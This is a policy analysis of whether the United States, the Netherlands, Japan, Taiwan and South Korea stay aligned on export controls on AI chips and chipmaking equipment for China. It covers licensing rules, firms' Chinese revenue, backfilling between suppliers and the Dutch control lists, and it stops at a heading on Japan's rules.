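# Whether the states and firms that control AI chip supply stay aligned on export controls

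## Who controls the supply of AI chips, and what they agreed

Export controls forbid firms to sell certain goods to certain buyers without a government's permission. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit China's access to the most capable AI processors and the machines that make them. It cannot do this alone, because the firms that control the supply are headquartered in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, each of which writes its own export law. Most of these firms also earn money in China.

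The policy works through chokepoints, which are steps in the supply chain that only one or a few firms can perform, so that their refusal blocks everyone downstream. A refusal by only some of those who control a chokepoint has little effect if the others keep selling, so the policy depends heavily on alignment. Alignment here means the degree to which the five governments control the same items, servicing and buyers, make similar licensing decisions, and keep doing so under pressure. It does not refer to the behaviour of AI systems.

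### One processor, from design to memory

Nvidia, a Californian company that owns no chip factories, is the leading designer of AI processors. AMD, also American, sells a rival line. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists AMD's MI308 and Nvidia's H20 as processors that Washington cleared for sale to China in August 2025. Huawei designs its own Ascend processors in China, so China has stronger domestic alternatives in design than in any other step of the supply chain. Chinese designers have more difficulty getting their chips made.

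Making a chip starts with lithography, which prints the design onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The machine projects the pattern in light onto a light-sensitive coating, shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, until the wafer is full and one layer is complete. This process repeats 100 or more times to make a whole chip, according to ASML, the Dutch firm that leads the field. The finest layers need a different kind of machine from the coarse ones.

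How fine a line a machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on how wide a cone of light its optics gather, a number called the numerical aperture:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Here k₁ represents what the factory can gain through better chemistry and computation. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The best of these, immersion DUV machines, keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35, according to the blogger manishklach in *Inside ASML*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, and the standard model has an aperture of 0.33. Dividing wavelength by aperture gives about 143 nm for immersion DUV and 41 nm for EUV, each multiplied by k₁. All else equal, EUV prints lines about 3.5 times finer.

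ASML puts the resolution of its standard EUV machines at 13 nm, and chipmakers use them for the most intricate layers of "7 nm", "5 nm" and "3 nm" chips. Those names refer to generations of manufacturing, called nodes, and no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. A factory without EUV can partly make up for this with immersion DUV, the next best technology, by exposing the same layer several times with offset patterns, though this takes longer and spoils more wafers. The argument over export controls therefore extended to immersion DUV as well.

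Nobody could replace ASML in EUV lithography. ASML's *Our products* calls the technology "unique to ASML". The company has an interest in that description, but the technology news site Silicon Canals also finds no other seller of production-ready machines, and puts the price of the newest type at about €350 million. Nikon of Japan is the only other firm that makes immersion DUV machines. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early-2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the Netherlands and Japan together more than 99 percent of the 2019 world market for lithography machines. The paper also estimated, almost four years ago now, that China's best lithography company, SMEE, was more than 15 years behind.

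Between rounds of printing, other machines lay down thin films, etch the pattern into them and check the result. Three Californian firms make many of these machines. Applied Materials is strongest in deposition, Lam Research in etching and KLA in inspection. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes in deposition and etching, and leads in the equipment that coats wafers and develops the printed pattern. How easily a supplier can be replaced varies from tool to tool. CSIS counts 11 types of advanced tool for which the American product had no foreign substitute in 2022. It says Dutch and Japanese firms had the skills to build substitutes if they thought the market worth it. With their help, Chinese factories might have recovered within one or two years, whereas China alone would probably have needed decades. The same paper estimates that the necessary research would cost billions or tens of billions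 of dollars, so one or two years looks optimistic. Even if substitutes took longer to build, the departure of American firms from the Chinese market would give Japanese rivals a new reason to move in and replace them, a practice the industry calls backfilling.

TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the processors that Nvidia designs. Two other firms, Samsung and Intel, make logic chips at or near TSMC's level, but neither could quickly take on its volume. A customer who switches to either firm also has to redo much of the design work for the new factory. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, was mass-producing 14 nm chips at some of its factories in 2022.

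AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack right beside them because a processor can only work as fast as data reaches it. Three firms supply HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In February 2026 the market researcher TrendForce (2026) judged that none of them could meet the needs of Rubin, Nvidia's new generation, alone, and expected Nvidia to buy from all three. By June, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), Samsung had been first to pass validation for the newest type, HBM4, and was shipping it, while a technical fault had delayed SK Hynix's mass production to the third quarter. Each supplier therefore has two possible replacements, but neither is large enough alone. A Chinese buyer refused by all three must turn to ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's efforts to make HBM. The Congressional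 Research Service noted that in September 2025 ChangXin could still buy American chipmaking tools because the US government had not put it on its list of barred buyers.

### The instruments

An export licence is a government's permission for one sale, or one class of sales, that is otherwise forbidden. A licence requirement amounts to a ban if officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", but it may be no more than paperwork if they review them "case by case". In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. It can require a licence based on the item, its use (such as making advanced chips) or the buyer.

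BIS restricts sales to particular buyers through the Entity List, which names people and organisations it reasonably believes are acting, or are likely to act, against US national security or foreign policy. BIS tells exporters that applications to sell to them most commonly face a presumption of denial. Any such list is limited because it restricts only the buyers it names. For example, after Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list Honor, and Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers.

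Firms can also legally avoid export controls by moving production to the country the controls target. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a CSIS survey of the allies' powers, describes a case from Japan. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, and the controls lost much of their effect.

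The United States extends its export controls to chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 FOREIGN-DIRECT PRODUCT (FDP) RULES*, a foreign-made good falls under US export law if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it is made by a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself such a product. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule can reach a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. Whether such a chip needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the use and the buyer. The version of the rule that covers AI chips applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting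 GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

A foreign-made product can also fall under US jurisdiction if it contains enough controlled American parts. BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* (2025) sets the general threshold at 25 percent of the product's value, and at 10 percent for a few embargoed countries, which do not include China. Under the general rule, ASML could send China a €100 million Dutch machine containing €20 million of controlled American parts without US approval.

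For certain chipmaking tools, though, the threshold is zero, so a single US-origin integrated circuit brings them under US law. Allen and Goldston point out that BIS counts a chip as US-origin if American machines made it, which covers practically every chip in the world. The zero threshold doesn't apply to one class of lithography equipment if the exporting country has put the item on its own control list. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, interprets these exemptions as the purpose of the design. In its account, the United States has no power to command foreign citizens as it commands its own, so it threatens to regulate their products and exempts the countries that adopt equivalent controls.

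### October 2022 and January 2023

The present arrangement descends from rules that BIS published on 7 October 2022. According to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), they restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, goods for supercomputers and certain chipmaking equipment. They also required a licence to supply any factory in China that made logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm or less, or storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more. BIS would presume denial for Chinese-owned factories and review applications for foreign-owned ones case by case. The rules also barred "US persons" (citizens and companies) from helping such factories without a licence.

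SMIC could legally keep buying American equipment for its 28 nm factories, even if that equipment could be used for both older and newer chips, but it could not buy the same machines for its 14 nm factories.

BIS said that it had "briefed and consulted" close allies, but the United States acted first and alone, which CSIS calls a major diplomatic gamble. Washington hurried partly because Chinese firms were buying chipmaking tools as fast as they could in expectation of controls. It also wanted to show that it would bear costs before asking others to. If Dutch and Japanese firms had then sold China the tools that American firms no longer could, the American firms would have lost revenue and faced stronger competitors, while the controls would have had almost no effect in China.

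At a meeting on 27 January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment (Mayer Brown, *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports*, 2023). None of the three governments published the text of the agreement. Madhani (2023) reported it for the Associated Press, citing one person who declined to be identified. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details remained open. The governments probably kept the agreement secret because they feared Chinese retaliation.

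The terms of the understanding are known partly by inference. People who knew the terms confirmed to CSIS that it restricted advanced lithography and forbade backfilling. CSIS inferred from American aims and Dutch law that it drew the line between immersion DUV machines and the older dry ones. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by SupplyChainBrain, reported that the Netherlands would bar ASML from selling some of its advanced machines to China and that Japan would set similar limits on Nikon.

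Two months later the Dutch and Japanese governments announced new controls. Neither named China as the target or mentioned an agreement with Washington, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch rules in September. Chinese factories used the interval to buy equipment. Allen and Goldston cite a Financial Times analysis of customs data in which China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, most of it from the Netherlands and Japan.

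Taiwan and South Korea were not parties to the January understanding. Taiwan had publicly said it would support enforcement of the American foreign direct product rule. South Korea came under pressure later, when the US rules of December 2024 extended controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Those rules restricted Korean memory and tools even when the seller shipped them from Korea. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes them as a dramatic widening of the direct product rule, combined with exemptions as a reward.

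No treaty binds the five governments. The closest thing to one is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a post-Cold War forum whose members agree on lists of sensitive goods, but it is poorly suited to coordinating chip controls. Its members include Russia but not Taiwan, and new entries need consensus and can take up to three years. Its founding document rules out measures directed against any one state and leaves each licensing decision to the government concerned. In early 2023, EUV machines were the only lithography machines on its list, so any controls the Dutch and Japanese promised beyond that rested on their own national law. Any of the five can loosen its rules without breaching an agreement among them, and no common body monitors whether they do.

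### Four tests of alignment

No treaty defines what the coalition's members must do, so their alignment has to be judged from what each government does.

1. Do the rules cover the same items and buyers? If Washington bars a tool and Tokyo allows its equivalent, the Chinese factory changes supplier and only the American firm loses. Kevin Wolf, a former senior US export control official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the understanding would not lead any ally to adopt controls like those of the Entity List. Two years later Allen and Goldston found that no ally had publicly imposed comparable controls on Chinese AI and chip firms.

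2. Do the governments control servicing alike? An installed machine needs spare parts, software, calibration and visiting engineers, so a ban on new sales leaves a great deal of capacity running. The American rule on US persons covers such help even when every part involved is foreign. The allies in Allen and Goldston's survey restricted services only for weapons of mass destruction, and did not class advanced chipmaking under that heading as Washington does.

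3. Do they grant exceptions and licences alike? Identical lists can produce opposite results. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial, and CSIS warned that a Dutch change of licensing policy might never become public. An outsider cannot settle this one from the law books, and has to look at what the firms actually ship. It applies to Washington as well, which approved the H20 in August 2025 on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.

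4. Does the arrangement hold under pressure from firms, from Washington and from Beijing? Firms want their sales back, and China has already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets in reply to American controls. Late in 2026 the open quarrel was between allies. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give them 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools before Washington applied its own to their firms, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*, reports. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, replied that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", a remark carried in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the dispute.

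## Measuring what each firm and state gives up

Press reports usually price an export control by the firm's Chinese revenue. That figure is easy to find, but it is rarely what the firm would lose. A better estimate for one year is:

annual cost = sales the new rule would stop × share the firm cannot resell elsewhere × profit margin on those sales

The first term leaves out sales that earlier rules already block, because those sales never appear in the accounts. Nvidia is the extreme case. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that H200 processors for China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, and that the company's next forecast assumed no data-centre revenue from China. Judging by the accounts, a total ban would cost Nvidia almost nothing, but the accounts don't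 show what Chinese customers would buy if there were no restrictions. Current sales can therefore show what further tightening would cost, but not what the existing controls cost or what a firm would gain if they were lifted.

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC need a different measure from the toolmakers, the firms that make the machines used in chip factories. The relevant figure for these three is sales to customers headquartered in China, because a memory chip delivered to an assembly plant there may leave again inside an American company's phone. Those sales should be sorted by product, since a limit on high-bandwidth memory doesn't affect ordinary memory. The two Korean firms also own factories in China, so controls on tools can hurt them as buyers.

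### The toolmakers' Chinese customers

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), gives a detailed count for the toolmakers. Committee staff spent 11 months gathering figures from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. They then marked every Chinese customer that was on one of three US lists or was a known affiliate of a listed firm. The lists were the Entity List, a Treasury list that restricts investment, and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

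The five firms sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. China's share of their combined revenue rose from about 25 percent to 39 percent.

| Fiscal year 2024 | Sales to China | Share of revenue | Sales to firms restricted at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | $11.6bn | 36% | $2.98bn |
| Tokyo Electron | $5.8bn | 44% | $1.23bn |
| Lam Research | $6.3bn | 42% | about $0.44bn |
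| Applied Materials and KLA | $14.3bn | 38% | about $0.35bn |
| All five | $38bn | 39% | $5.0bn |

The committee published only some of these numbers, but the others can be calculated from its percentages. For example, Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion was 21.3 percent of its Chinese revenue, so that revenue must have been about $5.8 billion. Caixin's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reports the committee's figures of 44 percent for Tokyo Electron and 36 percent for ASML. It also puts Applied Materials at 36 percent. Applied Materials and KLA averaged 38 percent, so KLA must have been somewhat above that. Lam's share had been only about 26 percent a year earlier.

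These figures are approximate because the firms' fiscal years end in different months and the committee converted euros and yen at fixed rates. The committee did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check the sums. It also wanted tighter controls, and its language reflects that. The revenue totals are still probably sound, since they come from the firms and the larger ones can be compared with published accounts.

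The last column shows sales to restricted firms. These sales were not necessarily illegal and may not have needed a licence. Two of the three lists do not control exports, and the third, the Entity List, does not ban all sales. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. SMIC's listing had an unusually permissive licensing policy, so applications to supply other listed firms may have been approved less often.

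The committee's numbers also give a rough estimate of the revenue allied firms could lose under the controls Washington wants. In 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron earned about $8.6 billion, or 19 percent of their combined revenue, from Chinese firms that were on the US lists by February 2025. About $5.6 billion of that was ASML's and $3 billion was Tokyo Electron's. A Dutch and Japanese ban on all sales to those firms would have put that revenue at risk. A ban covering all of China would have put $17.4 billion at risk, about twice as much.

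### Why Chinese sales rose after the first controls

China bought 14 percent of ASML's machines by value in 2022 and 29 percent in 2023, TrendForce reported, although controls had tightened in between. ASML attributed the increase to a backlog of Chinese orders. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, wrote in a statement quoted by TechPowerUp that Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered in the previous two years because world demand exceeded supply. When other customers postponed deliveries in 2023, ASML filled the Chinese orders. Several toolmakers gave the House committee a similar explanation.

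That accounts for 2023 fairly well, but China's share kept rising in 2024, and the mix of machines it bought suggests why. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three best immersion DUV models to China. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which all but certain advanced factories could still buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. In 2024 China bought 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold, up from 26 percent in 2022.

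Fear of further controls surely drove some of this buying, but Chinese buyers also took 64 percent of ASML's less advanced dry machines, up from 36 percent. Much of the buying must have been to equip new factories for older kinds of chip, with state funding. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69 percent of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024.

In January 2024, ASML expected export controls to reduce its sales in China by 10 to 15 percent that year, according to TechNode's *ASML forecasts 10-15% sales drop in Chinese market this year* (2024). Its sales there rose instead. The estimate could still have been right if sales would have risen even more without the controls, but nobody can observe what China would have bought in that case.

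Because customers bring orders forward, a minister who looks at a single quarter could also wrongly conclude that the Chinese market is vanishing or booming. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 27 percent to 42 percent between the second and third quarters of 2025, according to *ASML Q3 2025 slides*. A year later, ASML's Chinese revenue more than doubled from one quarter to the next, according to 中财网's *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

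### Has restraint become cheaper for the Netherlands?

ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. The decline from 2024 is less steep in euros than as a share of sales.

| | ASML's total sales | China's share | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €28.3bn | 36.1% | €10.2bn |
| 2025 | €32.7bn | 29.1% | €9.5bn |
| 2026 (forecast) | €44–45bn | about 20% | about €8.9bn |

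The shares for 2024 and 2025 come from *Strategic report* and the totals from *Financial performance*, both parts of ASML's annual report for 2025. The sales forecast for 2026 dates from October and comes from 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), another Chinese financial report. In late November, Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) still gave China's expected share as around 20 percent.

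China's share of ASML's revenue has almost halved in two years, but revenue from China has fallen by only about an eighth. The share fell mostly because AI has led customers elsewhere to buy far more. South Korea alone accounted for 45 percent of revenue in one quarter in early 2026, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. ASML could survive the loss of China more easily now than in 2024, but it would lose nearly as much revenue if it could not sell the machines to anyone else.

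In 2026 ASML could probably sell many of these machines elsewhere. Customers expect shortages to last until at least 2028, 金融界 reports. ASML had planned to raise its capacity for both standard EUV and immersion DUV machines by about 30 percent in 2027, and has since concluded that this won't be enough. It should therefore find another buyer fairly soon for an immersion machine it can't sell to a Chinese factory. Dry machines may be harder to sell elsewhere, since ASML described its mainstream business outside China as weak as recently as 2025. ASML can't shift its servicing income to other customers, because the machines it services are already in Chinese factories. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the usual estimate of that income as $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year.

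Revenue also overstates the loss because ASML doesn't have to buy parts for machines it doesn't build. Gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the product, is a fairer measure in the short run, when research and office costs don't change. ASML expects a gross margin of about 56 percent for 2026. If it lost all €8.9 billion and resold none of the machines, it would give up about €5 billion of gross profit, a fifth of the year's total. If it lost €1.1 billion of servicing but resold four-fifths of the machines, it would give up about €1.5 billion, or 6 percent. Both estimates use ASML's average margin, and the margin on Chinese orders could be quite different.

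The Dutch treasury's direct loss would be much smaller. At ASML's reported 2025 effective tax rate of 17.7 percent, those losses would reduce the company's tax bill by €0.3 billion to €0.9 billion, and not all of that tax goes to the Netherlands.

ASML would now lose less revenue by refusing sales to China, mainly because it is short of machines and only slightly because China buys less. This reduction is temporary. A ban agreed during the boom would probably outlast it, and in a slump ASML would lose a sale for every machine it refused to ship. Smaller losses would also not remove the Dutch government's political objection. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

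ASML might eventually have lost some of this revenue even without export controls. The House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, says Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market. If he is right, refusing sales now gives up only a few good years of revenue. Chinese toolmakers held 14 percent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2020, though they had no commercially viable DUV machine. One objection is that refusing sales gives those toolmakers a captive market. The committee answers that China already funds them about as fast as they can absorb the money. That seems too confident, because a factory that can still buy from ASML has little reason to accept a worse Chinese machine, whatever subsidy its maker receives.

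ASML's forecasts of its China sales deserve some suspicion. It predicted that China would provide a little over 25 percent of its machine sales in 2025, but the actual share was 33 percent. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) reports that miss, though it describes the 33 percent as China's share of total sales, which was 29.1 percent. In October 2025 ASML said that Chinese demand in 2026 would be "significantly lower" than in the two years before. Its first sales forecast for 2026, €34–39 billion, implied €6.8–7.8 billion from China at a 20 percent share, but China sales now look closer to €8.9 billion. These may be honest errors, since a busy market is hard to forecast, but a low number for China also suits ASML because its investors worry about dependence on Beijing and its critics in Washington watch the same figure.

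### Two suppliers and one customer

All of this treats each firm separately, but when two firms make similar tools, the cost to one of stopping sales depends on what the other does.

Suppose China buys $8 billion of a certain tool each year, half from an American firm and half from a Japanese one, and each earns a 30 percent profit on its sales. If one firm stops, the other can take over three-quarters of the abandoned orders. With backfilling on that scale, there are three outcomes:

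| | American profit | Japanese profit | Tools China loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell | $1.2bn | $1.2bn | none |
| Only the American firm stops | 0 | $2.1bn | $1bn of $8bn |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | $8bn of $8bn |

When the American firm stops alone, its rival's profit rises by $0.9 billion and China still gets seven-eighths of its tools.

No firm would choose to stop selling on these numbers, so any reason to stop must come from its government. Suppose each government values denying China all these tools at $2 billion a year, and values partial denial in proportion. Both would then prefer the last row to the first, because the last is worth $2 billion to each and the first $1.2 billion. But once the American firm has stopped, Japan does better by selling, because it gets $2.1 billion in profit plus an eighth of the $2 billion in security, or about $2.35 billion. The United States would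 face the same temptation if Japan stopped first, so each government wants the other to be bound before it acts.

If complete denial is worth $3 billion to each government, the problem is milder. Japan now does better by stopping if the Americans stop ($3 billion against about $2.5 billion), but it still loses by stopping alone, so it needs only to be sure that they will stop too. The problem changes in this way once denial is worth $2.4 billion. A government with no hope of being followed would have to value denial at more than $9.6 billion to gain by stopping, which helps to explain why CSIS called the American move of October 2022 a gamble.

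Allies can therefore disagree in good faith about how binding an agreement needs to be. A government that greatly fears Chinese chips will see the problem as one of trust, while a government that fears them less will see a constant temptation to sell.

### Etching tools and EUV

Lam Research and Tokyo Electron both make etching tools, so backfilling is most likely to appear between them. At first glance, the House committee's figures seem to show it clearly. From 2022 to 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to firms already under US restrictions fell by 56 percent, to $786 million, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to those firms more than tripled, to $4.2 billion.

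Most of that $4.2 billion can't be backfilling, though. ASML accounts for $2.98 billion, and its main product, lithography, has no American rival whose orders it could take. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion could be backfilling, since it is close to the roughly $1 billion the American firms lost.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because the list of restricted firms grew. Washington added the memory maker YMTC in December 2022, so Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted firms would have risen even if it had kept selling YMTC the same tools as before. The Chinese market was also growing fast for all suppliers. Lam sold about $900 million less in 2024 than in 2023 to customers that were already restricted, but its total sales to Chinese firms on the lists by February 2025, many of them added only in December 2024, rose by $2 billion.

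The committee has shown that the rules bind American firms more tightly than their rivals, but not that Tokyo Electron took Lam's orders. Showing that would require comparing the same factory's purchases of the same kind of tool before and after a listing. The toolmakers hold those records, and Washington could ask for them before it accuses Japan of backfilling.

EUV is simpler because ASML has no competitor. The share of orders that a rival takes over in the example above falls to zero, so the Dutch government can deny China every machine on its own. However, ASML bears the whole cost. The Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China in 2019, under heavy American pressure.

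After the EUV ban, Chinese chipmakers bought immersion DUV machines instead and used repeated exposures to make some of the chips that EUV would have made more cheaply. By IO+'s account, they bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV equipment between 2024 and early 2026. The substitute supplier was ASML itself, a possibility the two-supplier example leaves out, and these sales reduced the company's losses from the ban but also weakened the ban. A ban on immersion DUV would cost ASML more, because it would leave the company with much less to sell in China, and Nikon competes with ASML in immersion DUV but not in EUV. If asked to impose such a ban, the Dutch government would have good reason to insist that Japan do the same on the same day.

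### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, sets out the best-known theory of this kind of power. Farrell and Newman observe that global flows of payments, data and parts tend to pass through a few hubs, because each new user gains by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main examples are the internet and SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments.

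To use a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that can compel the firms that run it. In the chip coalition, the Netherlands has the most valuable single hub, ASML, while the United States has more developed means of forcing firms to comply, including the foreign direct product rule.

The theory explains less about who bears the losses. SWIFT loses little by cutting off a bank, but toolmakers that cut off China lose a customer that provided 39 percent of their revenue in 2024, and a customer that large has power of its own. Farrell and Newman note another limit, that states that fear being cut off will look for ways around the hub. Each cutoff gives them more reason to. China's progress has been slow in lithography, but Chinese firms already sell some other chipmaking tools.

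### What happened to American suppliers

The estimates so far are calculated from company accounts. Economists have also tried to measure how controls affected the firms that had to obey them. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) followed American firms whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. They asked whether controls separate only the goods and sectors they target, as they put it in *The Anatomy of Export Controls* on Liberty Street Economics.

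They found that affected suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones not named in any control, and less likely to take on new ones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, a trade law firm's summary, attributes this to fear that an innocent-looking customer might pass the goods to a restricted one. The suppliers did not make up for this by moving their supply chains home or to friendly countries. Together they lost $130 billion in stock-market value, and their profits and employment fell. In a later version, Crosignani and colleagues concluded that the controls impose heavy costs on the firms whose technology they are meant to protect.

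The $130 billion is investors' revised guess, made when the news broke, about all future profits, so it can't be compared with an annual figure like the toolmakers' $38 billion. It also reflects their fear of further controls and Chinese retaliation. The study covers controlled technology in general, including telecommunications, and chipmaking tools have since enjoyed an AI boom that investors could not have priced in. The finding about customers whom no control had named is more useful here, because it shows that cautious exporters give up legal sales too. Counting only the sales a rule forbids will therefore understate the cost, at least for American firms.

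*Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a newer study from the same bank by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, examines the losses of American mutual funds that owned shares in the affected suppliers. The suppliers' share prices dropped as soon as the controls appeared, and the funds had lower and more volatile returns, even when they were broadly diversified. Fund managers responded by selling shares of companies that export to China. An exporter's share price can therefore fall because of its Chinese business before any rule stops a sale. Both studies cover American firms, so neither shows whether Tokyo Electron gained what Lam lost.

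## Comparing the five governments' controls

Japanese law was the first factor in whether Tokyo Electron could take orders that Lam Research had to refuse. Each of the five governments keeps its own list of goods that need an export licence. Some also restrict sales to named buyers, or require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are meant for certain uses.

| | Goods on the list | Countries or chip firms named | Uses that trigger a licence |
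|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EU list, plus a Dutch list of chipmaking tools | None | Weapons |
| Japan | Multilateral lists, plus 23 chipmaking items and later additions | None, but China gets stricter licensing | Weapons |
| Taiwan | A list modelled on the EU's | Huawei and SMIC, since June 2025 | Weapons |
| South Korea | Multilateral lists | None comparable | Weapons |
| United States | Multilateral lists, plus AI processors, HBM and chipmaking tools | China and other arms-embargoed countries, and firms on the Entity List | Weapons, and making advanced chips or chipmaking tools |

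The last column matters most for older equipment. An American firm may need a licence even for an ordinary tool if it knows the tool will go to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extends this to any building physically connected to one that makes advanced chips, unless the exporter can show that the receiving building makes none. ASML, by contrast, can sell an older dry lithography machine to an advanced Chinese factory without a licence, because the Dutch list does not include dry machines.

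The United States added another controlled use in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced processors to a data centre in any country if it gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 processors would reach that limit.

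American rules also bind American citizens and companies abroad, who may not help ship the most advanced class of foreign-made tools to China or service them there, whoever the buyer is. Since October 2023, BIS has exempted individual Americans who work for firms based in allied countries. The Dutch and Japanese chip rules apply when goods, software or technology leave the country, and have no similar provision for citizens working abroad.

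### The Dutch list

The Dutch regulation, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), took effect on 1 September 2023. It forbids firms to export listed tools without a licence from the trade minister. "Export" here means leaving the EU, so firms need a licence to send a listed tool to South Korea as well as to China, but not to Germany.

The 2023 list covered lithography machines, three kinds of deposition tool, protective films for EUV masks, and the equipment used to make those films. A DUV lithography machine needed a licence if it met two tests, one of which was a resolution of 45 nm or finer, calculated with the earlier formula for the smallest feature, with k₁ fixed at 0.25.

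For an immersion machine this gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. A lens that works in air can't have an aperture above 1, so a dry machine using the same light can't get below about 48 nm. The resolution test therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones, as CSIS had inferred the unpublished understanding of January 2023 did.

The second test was overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine aligns a new pattern with one it printed earlier. Overlay matters most to factories without EUV, because their repeated exposures must line up. The regulation covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. According to van Gerven, in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*, these included ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. The NXT:1980i, with an overlay of about 1.6 nm, fell just outside the limit.

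In September 2024 the Dutch government closed that gap with an amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), that added immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. A further amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), took effect on 1 April 2025. It added cleaning, deposition and inspection tools, software that optimises patterns for DUV masks, and any upgrade that lets a listed scanner process at least 1 percent more wafers per hour.

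On 15 November 2025 the EU added immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better to its common list, and Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) removed them from the Dutch list. All 27 member states must now require a licence for these machines, and the Netherlands can't lift the requirement alone. The class that includes the NXT:1980i is still on the Dutch list, so a Dutch minister could end the licence requirement for that class by amending a regulation.

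The Dutch government also has wide discretion over individual sales. It judges applications case by case, "so this is not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). The minister can attach conditions to a licence, or withdraw it for foreign or security policy reasons.

### Japan's 23 items

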